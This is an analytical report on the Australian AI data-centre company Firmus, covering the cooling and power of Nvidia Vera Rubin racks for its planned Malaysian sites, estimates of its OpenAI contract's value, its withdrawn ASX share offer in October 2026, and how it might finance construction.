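The racks are available. Nvidia (2026) announced in May that production was increasing to full scale, and reported in its results of 17 November that the NVL72 had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Vera Rubin brought in US$20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Firmus's supply therefore depends more on its place in Nvidia's order queue and on the price than on whether Nvidia can make the racks. Shilov also reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing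 for the financial year that begins in early 2027, when Firmus would probably be buying for Malaysia.

Nvidia does not publish the rack's power consumption, according to the GPU rental company Spheron. The best public guide is *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, in which the server manufacturer Supermicro describes cooling equipment sized for 227 kilowatts per rack. That is about ten times the power an air-cooled rack could handle when Firmus was developing its immersion tanks, and more than twice what one of the tanks could handle.

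During training, a site's power demand can also jump or drop within a fraction of a second, because thousands of GPUs start and finish each step together. Nvidia has put capacitors in the rack to absorb these swings, and it says they provide 20 times more energy storage than before.

### What DSX and the HyperCube add

DSX is Nvidia's reference design for a whole data centre. It comes with digital models of the equipment, so an operator can test the power and cooling before building anything, as TechPlugged's *Vertiv plugs into NVIDIA’s next-gen Vera Rubin DSX AI factory blueprint* explains. Other companies turn the design into products. Siemens has published a version for planning the computers, cooling, electrical supply and controls together and adding capacity in large, fixed steps.

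The HyperCube is Firmus's physical version of such a step. Firmus says that each one holds 32 NVL72 racks, or 2,304 GPUs, and corresponds to two of Nvidia's standard "scale units". Supermicro's building block for Vera Rubin has half as many GPUs, 1,152. The layout is therefore largely Nvidia's, and Firmus contributes by prefabricating the equipment around the racks to reduce work on site.

Firmus seems to sell capacity in whole HyperCubes, since eight of them would hold 18,432 GPUs, almost exactly the number in its Melbourne contract.

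The Malaysian version will need some redesign. Firmus published the 32-rack layout when the GB300 was its next product, and Vera Rubin racks need more power and cooling. Firmus also calls the HyperCube "primarily liquid-cooled", which suits older racks that still use air for some components. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, so Firmus can leave out some of the air handling, but it has not yet run a large site this way.

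### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. A Vera Rubin rack removes this heat with liquid that flows through metal plates pressed against the chips. The liquid enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?*. Because the liquid warms by only ten degrees, a rack running at 227 kilowatts needs a flow of more than five litres per second.

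The warm liquid passes through a heat exchanger, where it heats a separate water loop that serves the building, and then returns to the rack. The building's loop carries the heat outdoors, where it can be released through dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans, or cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water.

Dry coolers can only cool water to a few degrees above the temperature of the outside air. Older data centres need colder water, so they have to run refrigeration, which uses a lot of electricity. A water temperature limit of 45°C makes refrigeration unnecessary in many places, and Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* claims that the DSX design consumes no water.

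Kuala Lumpur's heat makes this difficult but probably not impossible. Afternoon temperatures are usually around 33°C and rarely pass 37°C, which leaves a gap of 8 to 12 degrees. The dry cooler and the heat exchanger each use up several degrees of that gap, and hot air drifting from one cooler into the next can narrow it further. Firmus would need large coolers with their fans running hard for much of the year. Melbourne's hottest days, which can pass 43°C, are harder to handle but rare.

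Cooling towers would give Firmus more cooling margin, even in humid air, but they consume water. Supermicro includes them in its Vera Rubin blueprint, so a site with these racks may still consume water for cooling. Firmus did not say in its September announcement which cooling method it would use in Malaysia.

The choice greatly affects water use. TechRadar reported that Nvidia's approach cuts consumption from 2.6 million gallons (about 10 million litres) per megawatt a year to almost nothing. The starting figure is plausible, since removing a megawatt of heat for a year by evaporation alone takes about 13 million litres. At Nvidia's starting figure, a 100 MW site would use 2.7 million litres a day, about 2% of what Malaysia's water regulator had approved for data centres in Johor and two other states by early 2025.

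### Testing Firmus's efficiency claims

Firmus claims that its cooling uses about 33% less energy and 99% less water, according to Market Matters, an Australian investment site. The energy claim roughly matches Firmus's design PUE of 1.10 only if compared with the 2020 world average, which includes many old buildings. Compared with a new data centre with a PUE of 1.20, the saving would be only 8%.

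The water claim is believable for a site with dry coolers, but any competitor that installs them can make the same claim. Much of the advantage also comes from Nvidia's racks, which every neocloud can buy. Firmus had a better case for its technology when it cooled ordinary servers in tanks and most of the industry used air.

Firmus does not appear to have published metered energy or water figures from either of its operating sites, so these numbers are best treated as design targets. Firmus runs a 3 MW site in a former basement car park in Singapore, where the climate is almost the same as Kuala Lumpur's. A year of electricity and water readings from that site would be better evidence for Malaysia than anything from Tasmania, although a 100 MW site must remove about thirty times as much heat.

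Firmus gains more from better cooling by freeing up power for computers than by cutting its electricity bill. If the PUE of a site with 100 MW of computers rose from 1.10 to 1.20, cooling and other systems would need another 10 MW, which would cost about US$10 million a year at Malaysia's average tariff. If the grid connection were already full, Firmus would have to leave out about 10 MW of computers and forgo the income from them, which could be more than US$100 million a year at the prices estimated below. According to the blogger manishklach, Nvidia's documentation says that running at 45°C can leave room for up to 10% more racks within the same power supply.

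### Step one: megawatts

Based on Sean's figures, Launceston's 84 MW and Batam's 360 MW leave at most 421 MW for OpenAI's two Malaysian sites and any others.

The two Malaysian sites may have less than 421 MW. Firmus is developing five sites, and Launceston, Batam and the two in Malaysia make only four. The fifth could be a second site in Tasmania or Indonesia. If it took a third of the 421 MW, the Malaysian sites would have about 280 MW. Firmus could also have counted Batam as two sites, in which case the Malaysian sites could have the full 421 MW. OpenAI may not have reserved all of either Malaysian site, and some of the capacity may belong to Meta, which signed another contract with Firmus in September.

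Firmus's contracted total of more than 900 MW offers a partial check. Melbourne, Singapore, Launceston and Batam together come to about 490 MW, so at least 410 MW must be somewhere else. The confirmation is weak because Sean's figures probably also come from Firmus.

The megawatt figures may not all measure the same thing. Sean gives Launceston 84 MW and Firmus earlier planned 90 MW, but Aurora Energy (2026) agreed to supply up to 104 MW for the company's Tasmanian operations. The larger number presumably includes cooling, other equipment and some spare capacity. If Sean's Malaysian figures are on the same basis as his Launceston figure, a site listed at 100 MW could need about 124 MW from the grid.

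### Step two: processors

Firmus's older projects show how much power it allows for each GPU. Each figure below is the power for a site or design divided by its number of GPUs, so it includes a share of the power for CPUs, networking and sometimes cooling.

| Site or design | Processor | Kilowatts per GPU | GPUs per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne: 42 MW, 18,400 GPUs | GB300 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
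| Launceston: 90 MW, 36,000 GPUs | GB300 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Batam: 360 MW, up to 170,000 GPUs | Several generations | 2.1 | 47,000 |
| Nvidia's DSX design: 100 MW, 40,000 GPUs | Vera Rubin | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Supermicro's building block: 5 MW, 1,152 GPUs | Vera Rubin | 4.3 | 23,000 |

The Launceston figure is based on the assumption that all 36,000 GPUs belong to the first 90 MW. Reports described them as part of a two-stage plan, but spreading them over nearly 400 MW would give each one more than 10 kilowatts, which is far too much. The Batam figure looks too low for a campus with many newer chips, and "up to 170,000" may be more than Firmus ever expects to run at once.

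The two Vera Rubin designs differ by almost a factor of two in the power they allow per rack. Supermicro's design allows 5 MW for 16 racks, or about 310 kilowatts each. The racks would draw about 3.6 MW at their full 227 kilowatts each, and the rest has to cover storage, networking, cooling and spare capacity. Nvidia allows only 180 kilowatts per rack, including a share of everything else. Its figure relies on DSX with a feature called MaxLPS, and Nvidia probably assumes that the racks do not all run at full power at the same time.

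Adjusting the Melbourne figure gives another estimate. In its June datasheet, Nvidia assumed 1,800 watts for each Rubin GPU in a smaller system, the NVL4, while the GB300's GPUs are rated at up to 1,400 watts. Increasing Melbourne's 2.3 kilowatts per GPU in proportion gives about 2.9 kilowatts, or 34,000 GPUs per 100 MW. That seems a reasonable central estimate, within a range of 23,000 to 40,000. For comparison, a national AI project in Japan that Nvidia is supporting will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs.

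If OpenAI has all 421 MW, it would get between 97,000 and 168,000 GPUs, in roughly 42 to 73 HyperCubes. The central estimate is about 143,000 GPUs. These numbers could change if Firmus switches to a newer Nvidia model for a site that opens in 2028.

### Step three: price

The best public guide to what Firmus charges is Batam, where it expects US$25 billion to US$30 billion from customers in the first six years. Spread over 360 MW, that is US$11.6 million to US$13.9 million per megawatt a year, or about US$1.2 billion to US$1.4 billion a year for 100 MW. At those rates, with 34,000 GPUs per 100 MW, OpenAI would pay roughly US$3.90 to US$4.70 per GPU per hour.

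This estimate could be too low, because Firmus is installing Batam's machines through 2027 and 2028 and much of the campus will be unfinished for part of the first six years. If the campus earns the equivalent of five full years' rent in that time, the price rises to between US$13.9 million and US$16.7 million per megawatt. The commitments may cover only part of the capacity, which would raise the price of that part further. Firmus may also expect some revenue after those six years, since its arrangement with Nvidia runs to 2034.

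But OpenAI could pay less than Batam's customers, which are younger companies that need Nvidia's credit support. OpenAI is a far larger buyer with many other suppliers. It could also have got a discount by paying some of the rent in advance.

Three other figures suggest that the price is nearer the top of the Batam range, or above it:

- Over 900 MW, the US$72.8 billion of future contracts reported from the share offer document is US$13.5 million per megawatt a year if the contracts average six years, and US$16.2 million if they average five.
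- In April, before the Batam announcement, Firmus told investors it had a revenue pipeline of US$9.1 billion, mostly from two customers, according to a summary of the Australian Financial Review's *Firmus Talks Up Data Centre Sale-and-Leasebacks in IPO Pitch* (2026). If that covered Melbourne and Launceston, it works out at US$12 million per megawatt a year over six years, or US$14.4 million over five.
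- Information Age put the cost of building the five sites at US$51 billion, or about US$5.9 billion per 100 MW. At the bottom of the Batam range, five years' rent would bring in slightly less than that, before Firmus paid for electricity or interest.

The construction figure may be in Australian dollars rather than US dollars. It is nearly twice the cost per megawatt that Firmus estimated for its Australian programme in 2025, and elsewhere in the same article Information Age wrote "$51 billion" without specifying US dollars. If the figure is in Australian dollars, the cost would be about US$4.2 billion per 100 MW. The article also mentions US$20 billion or A$20 billion of "combined contract revenue", but this does not help settle the price because it is unclear whether the amount is yearly or a total.

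The table combines the three steps, using the original Batam price and assuming a six-year contract. OpenAI's contract could be shorter or longer.

| Capacity for OpenAI | Vera Rubin GPUs | Rent per year | Rent over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 23,000–40,000 | US$1.2–1.4 billion | US$6.9–8.3 billion |
| 280 MW | 65,000–112,000 | US$3.2–3.9 billion | US$19–23 billion |
| 421 MW | 97,000–168,000 | US$4.9–5.8 billion | US$29–35 billion |

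### Checking the result against Firmus's contract totals

Another estimate of the contract's value comes from the gap between the US$72.8 billion reported from the offer document and the US$19.4 billion in Firmus's accounts. Subtracting the expected Batam revenue from that gap leaves US$23 billion to US$28 billion. If the OpenAI contract makes up most of that remainder, it would cover roughly 280 to 410 MW at Batam's prices, close to the estimate from Sean's figures.

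However, the US$19.4 billion may already include OpenAI's contract. Melbourne and Launceston have only about 126 MW between them and would bring in around US$10 billion over six years, so Firmus must have counted at least one other large contract, which could be OpenAI's or the second one with Meta. If it is OpenAI's, subtracting the US$9.1 billion pipeline from April leaves about US$10 billion for it, enough for 125 to 150 MW.

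OpenAI's contract is therefore probably worth between US$10 billion and US$30 billion. The upper half of that range fits the planned capacity better, because no other customer seems likely to have signed for so much of it by September. Even US$10 billion would be about 200 times Firmus's revenue in the year to June 2026. The contract would be small compared with OpenAI's US$250 billion commitment to Microsoft.

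Knowing the capacity of the Malaysian sites would narrow the estimate of the contract's value more than knowing the price per megawatt. The highest plausible capacity is more than three times the lowest, while the highest price per megawatt is less than one and a half times the lowest.

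## Firmus's attempt to list on the stock exchange, September to October 2026

Firmus began meeting investors about a listing on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) within about a week of announcing the OpenAI contract. *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (Dina, 14 September 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company wanted to raise up to US$5 billion. In April it had planned to raise US$2 billion. The initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, would have been the second-largest in Australian history, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026).

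The term sheet, a short summary of the offer for investors, still put the amount to be raised at about US$5 billion (A$7.1 billion). The banks could sell about US$500 million more in shares if demand was strong. On 29 September Firmus added a contract with Meta for capacity in Southeast Asia, and by early October it had set a price of A$11 a share. That price valued the company at A$43.7 billion and would have made it one of the 20 largest on the exchange, according to The Bull's *Firmus IPO (ASX: AIF) Locks In Shares At A$11* (2026). Trading was due to start on 23 October.

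According to Information Age, Firmus planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds on buying and installing servers in Tasmania and Southeast Asia. Most of the money was for Nvidia processors at Batam, according to The Bull's *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026), so OpenAI's Malaysian sites may have been due to receive only a small part of it.

The rest of the building programme depended on about US$30 billion of new debt. The shares and debt together come to US$35 billion, or A$50 billion. This is close to the "$51 billion" that Information Age gave as the cost of the five unfinished sites, which suggests that its figure was in Australian dollars.

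### How banks collect bids

Banks price most large share sales through a bookbuild. The banks running the sale, called lead managers, show a draft of the offer document to pension funds and other large investors. Each investor replies with the number of shares it would buy and the most it would pay per share. The banks count the bids from the highest price down until every share has a buyer. The price of the last bid counted is the highest at which the whole offer would sell. The banks usually set the offer price slightly below that, so that the shares are more likely to rise on the first day of trading.

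Firmus set a single price of A$11 a share before bidding closed, so the bids could only show how many shares investors wanted at that price. It had about 645 million shares to sell. According to 杨's article *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, around half were for existing backers, including Nvidia, Coatue, Blackstone and Jane Street. That left about A$3.5 billion of shares to sell to new investors.

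On 6 October The Bull reported that indicative bids already exceeded the A$7.1 billion on offer. Firmus had brought the closing date forward by a day, to Thursday 8 October. If the bids included some from existing backers, demand from new investors was much smaller than the total.

Indicative bids are not binding. A fund that expects to receive a third of its order has a reason to ask for three times what it wants. If other bidders then drop out, the fund has to cut its order quickly or end up with too many shares, so a fully subscribed offer can lose its bids within a day or two.

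Some funds also had a reason to bid largely regardless of Firmus's prospects: they could hope to sell the shares to index funds within weeks. At a valuation of A$43.7 billion, the company would have qualified for quick entry into two of Australia's main share indices, and funds that track those indices would have had to buy the shares.

### From CDC's disclosure to the withdrawal

On Tuesday 6 October Greg Boorer, the founder of CDC Data Centres, disclosed that his company and Firmus had abandoned their partnership because they were "misaligned". According to 金融界's *48小时，306亿美元IPO不搞了* (2026), investors began cancelling orders in large numbers two days before the book closed, which would be around the time of Boorer's disclosure. The article blamed the rapid rise in Firmus's valuation and did not name CDC as the trigger.

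By Wednesday night the team running the sale was considering cutting the price to A$9 a share. On Thursday two Australian newspapers, citing anonymous sources, reported a price of around A$8.25. According to 杨's summary of a Bloomberg report, the price had gone as low as A$8 while Firmus tried to hold it at A$8.25. The order book closed on Thursday without a confirmed price.

Firmus withdrew the offer on the morning of Friday 9 October. Its board said that, given "recent market volatility", the available terms "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the company's business". The board said Firmus would look for private capital and consider other public and private options.

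Shares in Maas Group, which supplied Firmus and owned 3.2% of it, fell 22% on the Thursday and another 7% on the Friday. Maas's stake would have been worth more than A$1 billion at A$11 a share, so its shareholders had been counting on the listing.

### What Firmus lost with CDC

Oliver Curtis, Firmus's co-chief executive, replied that the two companies had "mutually agreed earlier this year" to end the partnership. Under the plan they announced in October 2025, CDC was to house up to 1.6 gigawatts of Firmus's machines around Australia.

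Firmus kept all its operating capacity because, according to Sean, its machines for Meta are still in CDC's Melbourne hall. It lost the prospect of buildings for the other 1,560 MW or so, which CDC had never firmly promised. This did not directly affect the OpenAI contract, since CDC had no announced role in Malaysia.

The timing of the disclosure did more harm. On 14 September, Dina was still describing a flagship programme of 1.6 GW across five Australian locations. But before Boorer spoke, The Bull described the same programme, Project Southgate, as a 430 MW development on three Tasmanian sites. Firmus had probably reduced the plan in its investor material by then, which supports Curtis's account. Even so, a fund manager who learned of the split from the news, with two days left to bid, could reasonably ask what else Firmus had not announced.

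### The bankers' claims of strong demand

Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Brisbane broker Morgans were the offer's joint lead managers. Morgans had told clients by email that the offer was oversubscribed. Information Age reported that the offer's underwriters and brokers had described interest as "well in excess of the offer size".

ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, began asking about these statements after Senator Dave Sharma passed on complaints from institutional investors. Its chair, Sarah Court, told a Senate hearing on 29 October that ASIC was making inquiries but had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Queenslander's *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026). Lead managers must have a reasonable basis for what they say about demand. ASIC found in a 2018 report that overstating demand could amount to misleading and deceptive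 conduct.

Morgans's email may have been accurate on the day it was sent, because indicative bids can disappear quickly. ASIC would need to know how many bids came from existing shareholders, and whether the brokers corrected their statements once orders fell. ASIC is also looking at how Morgans managed its conflicts of interest, because the broker reportedly held a significant stake in Firmus while selling the shares to clients. Court cautioned that the offer's failure was not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

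### What the OpenAI contract did for the offer

Dina wrote that the OpenAI contract helped sell Firmus to investors even though its value was secret. The contract raised Firmus's contracted capacity above 900 MW and gave it a second famous customer just as it began meeting investors. But it can't explain the whole rise in Firmus's valuation, which had already nearly doubled between April and August.

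Coverage of the offer document does not appear to give the value or length of the OpenAI contract, or the conditions under which either company could end it. Large investors may have seen more, because Australian companies often show institutions a draft and publish the final prospectus only after the bookbuild. The final prospectus must contain what investors reasonably need to judge the company, so a completed listing would probably have made some of the contract's terms public.

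OpenAI's involvement also carried a risk for investors. SB Energy, the SoftBank company that is building data centres for OpenAI in Texas and Ohio, paused its own IPO in late September. Investors had questioned its valuation of about US$60 billion and its heavy dependence on OpenAI, and the US securities regulator had sent further questions, according to 杨. Firmus was in a somewhat better position because Meta was also a customer. But if OpenAI stopped paying, or cancelled because the site was late, Firmus could be left with loans and machines in Malaysia and no tenant.

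The fund managers whom 杨 quoted objected to the price and to how much remained unknown. None mentioned a lack of customers. Ke Yan of Shenton Research, a firm that analyses share offers, told Reuters that the dividing line among data-centre listings was whether a company had signed customers and secured power. Firmus had signed customers, but its contract with OpenAI does not secure power in Malaysia.

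### US$19.4 billion or US$72.8 billion of future contracts

Firmus's accounts and its offer document reportedly gave very different totals for expected contract revenue. Three other figures are relevant to the difference.

| Figure | Where it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US$9.1 billion | Presentation to investors, April 2026 | Revenue pipeline, mostly from two customers |
| US$25–30 billion | Batam announcement, June 2026 | Expected commitments over the first six years |
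| US$19.4 billion | Directors' letter in the accounts for the year to June 2026 | Future contracts with large technology companies |
| US$72.8 billion | Offer document, as reported | Future contracts |
| A$20 billion or US$20 billion | Information Age, October 2026 | "Combined contract revenue" once all the sites are open |

The simplest explanation is that the two totals include different customers. The directors' letter would exclude Batam's younger AI companies, whose expected payments equal about half of the difference. OpenAI's and Meta's September contracts could account for much of the rest. Firmus may also have counted optional extensions, or revenue from Batam after the first six years.

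Alternatively, someone may have mistaken Australian dollars for US dollars. A$72.8 billion is about US$51 billion, only a little more than the total of US$44 billion to US$49 billion from the accounts and Batam. In that case, most of OpenAI's contract would have to be included in the US$19.4 billion already, and the contract would be worth near the bottom of the estimated range of US$10 billion to US$30 billion.

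Information Age's figure of 20 billion fits the larger total if it is a yearly amount in Australian dollars. A$20 billion is US$14 billion, which comes to US$70 billion over five years. If the figure is a total in US dollars, it is probably the US$19.4 billion in the accounts, rounded up.

The two totals can't be fully reconciled without the definition in the offer document. The difference mattered to anyone deciding whether to pay A$11 a share, because Firmus was aiming for US$5.75 billion of earnings before interest and tax in the financial year to June 2028, according to The Bull. Spread over five or six years, US$19.4 billion is less than US$4 billion of revenue a year, so it could not produce that profit even if Firmus had no costs. The profit target, and the share price based on it, therefore relied on contracts outside the US$19.4 billion, many of them probably with young companies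 whose credit Nvidia has to support.

### From US$10.5 billion in August to A$43.7 billion in October

Some of the apparent rise in Firmus's value comes from stating the October figure in Australian dollars and the August figure in US dollars. The October valuation of A$43.7 billion was about US$30.6 billion, nearly three times the August valuation of US$10.5 billion. It probably also includes the US$5 billion that Firmus planned to raise by selling new shares. If so, the proposed value of the existing company was about US$25.6 billion, 2.4 times the August valuation.

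The table applies the same calculation to the lower prices that the press reported, on the assumption that Firmus would have sold the same number of shares at each price.

| Price a share | Value including new money | Existing company compared with August |
|---|---|---|
| A$11 | A$43.7 billion (US$30.6 billion) | 2.4 times |
| A$9 | A$35.8 billion (US$25.0 billion) | 2.0 times |
| A$8.25 | A$32.8 billion (US$22.9 billion) | 1.8 times |
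| A$8 | A$31.8 billion (US$22.2 billion) | 1.8 times |

Even at A$8, the investors who bought in August would have made a paper gain of nearly 80% in two months.

The main events of those two months were the contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Firmus's profit target is roughly 40% to 47% of yearly revenue, if US$72.8 billion in revenue is spread evenly over five or six years. At that margin, an OpenAI contract of US$10 billion to US$30 billion would earn between US$4 billion and US$14 billion before interest and tax over its life. The proposed rise in the company's value was about US$15 billion. Meta's new contract would have had to be very profitable to make up the difference, and Firmus would still have had to pay interest on its loans to build the sites.

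The lead managers used an unusual measure to justify the price. Antony Currie, a Reuters Breakingviews columnist whom 杨 cited, called it "EV+1/EBIT+2". It is the company's value plus the net debt it expects to have in one year, divided by the operating profit it expects in two years. The argument for it is that developers borrow up to 90% of the cost of a data centre and can start earning from it in about a year, so current financial statements show little of the business.

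At A$11 a share, with US$30 billion of debt, Firmus would have cost about 10.5 times its target profit. The Bull gave a multiple of 13, but appears to have divided a value in Australian dollars by a profit in US dollars.

Critics cited by 杨 objected that companies can easily manipulate the measure, and that any delay to permits, equipment, power or water postpones the profit. The target for the year to June 2028 was based on every planned site operating fully, but Firmus had given itself until September 2028 to get all five ready for service. According to 杨, the draft prospectus did not forecast any results beyond June 2027, so the US$5.75 billion was probably a target or an analyst's projection outside the formal forecasts.

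Morgan Stanley had suggested that Firmus could be worth between US$65 billion and US$90 billion. As a lead manager of the listing, it had a strong interest in a high price, and even its lowest figure was more than twice the valuation investors rejected.

### Market volatility or the price

Firmus's explanation has some support. In the week of the withdrawal, the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.36%, the highest in 24 years, according to 杨. Higher yields make borrowing more expensive, and one extra percentage point on US$30 billion of debt would cost Firmus US$300 million a year, about 5% of its target profit. A delay to a 1.3-gigawatt campus for Oracle that week also reminded investors how easily these projects fall behind schedule. SB Energy had paused its offer less than three weeks earlier.

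But investors were still financing data centres. Nscale had just raised US$3.36 billion before its planned listing, though with convertible debt, which gives investors a claim to repayment that shares don't. DayOne, Firmus's partner at Batam, still planned to raise up to US$5 billion in the United States from November, at a valuation of US$20 billion. Switch, an American data-centre company, had filed confidentially for an IPO. Earlier in the year, investors had bought into even larger offers from SpaceX, the Chinese memory maker CXMT and the AI chip company Cerebras.

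Australian investors gave reasons specific to Firmus. Lochlan Halloway, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, said the offer showed signs of a boom and called the sharp rise in valuation a warning sign. Kirit Hara of the fund manager Merlon said his firm's process did not allow it to buy hopes and dreams. Romano Sala Tenna of Katana could not make the basic arithmetic work, and Joseph Koh of Blackwattle saw too many unknowns.

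The company's accounts support their caution. At the offer price, Firmus was worth about 600 times its revenue in the year to June 2026. It expected to lose 77 million dollars in the following six months (Australian dollars according to The Bull, US dollars according to 杨). Either amount would mean that losses were growing. Only about 5% of the capacity Firmus had sold was operating, compared with about 25% at NextDC, an established Australian data-centre company. NextDC also needs far less money to build the rest of the capacity it has sold, because it rents out space and its customers buy their own processors.

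NextDC's chief executive, Craig Scroggie, had already questioned whether Firmus could build suitable data centres for the cost it claimed. He compared its designs to a Bunnings Warehouse, a large Australian hardware shop, according to Capital Brief's *NextDC’s Craig Scroggie throws shade at Firmus*. Scroggie competes with Firmus and was raising A$2.2 billion from investors at the time, so he had an incentive to criticise it. His doubt still matters because higher building costs would raise Firmus's debt and reduce the profit on contracts it had already signed.

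New investors had another reason to hold back, because existing shareholders could sell heavily soon after the listing and push down the price. The Bull reported that they could sell up to 58% of their shares from the first day of trading. At A$11 each, those shares were worth about A$21 billion, three times the size of the offer. 杨 put the limit at 20% of their holdings, which would still be about as much stock as the whole offer. The two figures may describe different groups of shareholders.

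Nvidia's part in the offer also drew the familiar criticism of circular financing. New investors had to judge whether Nvidia was buying because it thought the shares were worth A$11 or because it wanted to sell chips.

The listing probably failed mainly because of the price. Bad markets made it harder to sell an expensive offer, but they do not explain why an offer at about A$8, more than a quarter below the original price, still did not go ahead. The board said in effect that investors would not pay what the directors thought the company was worth, which is also consistent with this explanation.

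Firmus had a reason to accept less. According to Sean, some of its investors were entitled to bonus shares, at the expense of the other shareholders, if it had not listed by 30 November. Rob Talevski, chief executive of the broker Webull Australia, said that investors forget quickly and that Firmus could try to list again later at a lower valuation.

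## Paying for the Malaysian sites after the failed listing

Firmus's audited accounts for the year to 30 June 2026 show that it committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam, with up to US$550 million of prepayments due by December, according to Sean. The prepayments are almost eleven times the year's revenue of US$50.8 million. Three weeks after Firmus withdrew its share offer, Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) cited filings with the financial regulator as evidence that billions of dollars of chip purchases were in doubt.

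Firmus can probably afford the prepayments. Investors committed US$2 billion to it in August, and its co-chief executive, Oliver Curtis, said the money would pay for expansion in Australia and the early steps at Batam, according to techpartner.news' *Firmus raises $2.8b for AI factory expansion*. The other US$7.75 billion will be harder to pay. Firmus will presumably owe most of it as Nvidia delivers the chips in 2027 and 2028.

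Not every report on Batam includes such a purchase. TNW's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* described Nvidia's DSX programme as sharing revenue "rather than requiring upfront purchase", but the audited accounts are better evidence. According to The Tech Capital's *Can data centre owners still afford to ignore deployability?*, the arrangement spares customers from underwriting large infrastructure commitments, which leaves Firmus to make them with Nvidia's support.

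The whole building programme costs far more than the chips for Batam. Information Age puts the total at $51 billion, probably in Australian dollars, which would be about US$36 billion.

Costs per megawatt also suggest that the programme's total is in Australian dollars. Spread over Batam's 360 MW, the chip commitment comes to US$2.3 billion per 100 MW. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, puts the construction cost of a 100 MW AI data centre in Australia at A$1.5 billion to A$2.0 billion. If that excludes the chips, the two together come to between US$3.4 billion and US$3.7 billion. That range is closer to the programme's cost per 100 MW if the total is in Australian dollars (US$4.2 billion) than if it is in US dollars (US$5.9 billion).

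Two Malaysian sites with a combined 280 to 421 MW would cost roughly US$12 billion to US$18 billion at US$4.2 billion per 100 MW, and the US$8.3 billion commitment covers none of this.

### A 100 MW site, month by month

The example below estimates how much money Firmus would need for a 100 MW site in Malaysia before OpenAI's rent begins, and how long it would take to repay it. It rests on these assumptions:

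- Firmus pays for the building, including its power and cooling equipment, in 12 monthly instalments totalling US$1.2 billion.
- The servers and network cost US$3.0 billion. Firmus pays 7% when it orders them in month 6, about the same share as the Batam prepayments, and the rest in three equal parts on delivery.
- OpenAI begins using the whole site in month 16 and pays at the end of each month, with no advance.
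- The rent is US$1.3 billion a year, or US$108 million a month, based on Batam's expected prices. Electricity, staff and maintenance cost US$15 million a month.
- Firmus pays 8% a year on all the money it uses, roughly what CoreWeave paid on its more expensive loans. The example ignores tax.

| Month | Event | Payment | Amount owed at the end, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Construction | US$100 million a month | US$0.51 billion |
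| 6 | Firmus orders the servers | US$310 million | US$0.82 billion |
| 7–10 | Construction | US$100 million a month | US$1.25 billion |
| 11 | First delivery | US$1.03 billion | US$2.28 billion |
| 12 | Second delivery, building finished | US$1.03 billion | US$3.33 billion |
| 13 | Last delivery | US$930 million | US$4.28 billion |
| 14–15 | Installation and testing | None | US$4.34 billion |
| 16 | OpenAI's first rent | Firmus keeps US$93 million after running costs | US$4.28 billion |
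| 72 | Firmus repays the last of the money | | Nothing |

About 70% of the spending falls in the three months when the servers arrive. Firmus then needs 57 months of rent to repay what it owes. A five-year contract would leave it with about US$370 million, the building and the old servers. A sixth year would add about US$1.1 billion, so Firmus's profit depends heavily on the length of OpenAI's contract, which has not been published.

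A three-month delay after the servers arrive would cost about US$87 million in extra interest. If OpenAI's term began only when the site opened, Firmus could still make a profit. If the contract had a fixed end date, Firmus would also lose three months of rent and would not quite recover its costs.

### Private shares

On the day Firmus withdrew the offer, it was negotiating with existing investors to raise US$2 billion to US$3 billion privately, possibly through a mix of shares and debt, according to TMTPost's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a report citing unnamed people. These investors had planned to buy about half of the US$5 billion offer, so Firmus was now seeking roughly the same amount from them.

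Later in October, Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus*. Neither company appears to have announced a completed investment by early December.

Firmus had sold shares privately before, when it delayed an earlier plan to list after a lukewarm response to its meetings with investors, according to Capital Brief's *‘Substantial upside remains’*. It sold those shares at $230 each, up from $145 in April. Getting a higher price again would be harder, because existing investors now know that public investors would not pay even A$8 a share in the October offer.

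Firmus would not have to repay money raised by selling new shares, but the sale would reduce the existing owners' stake. If Firmus raised US$2.5 billion at its August valuation of US$10.5 billion, the new shares would make up 19% of the company. At the valuation implied by A$8 a share, they would make up about 12%.

The listing plan relied on about six dollars of debt for each dollar raised from shares. If lenders accepted the same ratio, US$2 billion to US$3 billion in new shares would support US$14 billion to US$21 billion of spending. That would be enough for 330 to 500 MW of the 865 MW Firmus is building or planning. Firmus would have to delay some sites or find other money.

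### Loans, advances and landlords

Firmus arranged its US$10 billion debt facility for the Australian programme, so it may not help in Malaysia. The obvious alternative is a separate loan secured on the machines and OpenAI's contract. If lenders covered 80% of the example site's US$4.34 billion, Firmus would have to find the other US$870 million or so. Each extra percentage point of interest on the loan would cost it about US$35 million a year.

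Banks were still lending to data centres in Malaysia just after the failed listing. Seven banks provided another RM15 billion (US$3.67 billion) for DayOne's data centres in Johor, doubling the financing it had secured there since 2025 (Hsiao, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*, 2026). But DayOne develops data centres, and buildings and power connections hold their value better than chips. The loan also came before the US export rule of November. The US restrictions added uncertainty to an industry that already faced questions about financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

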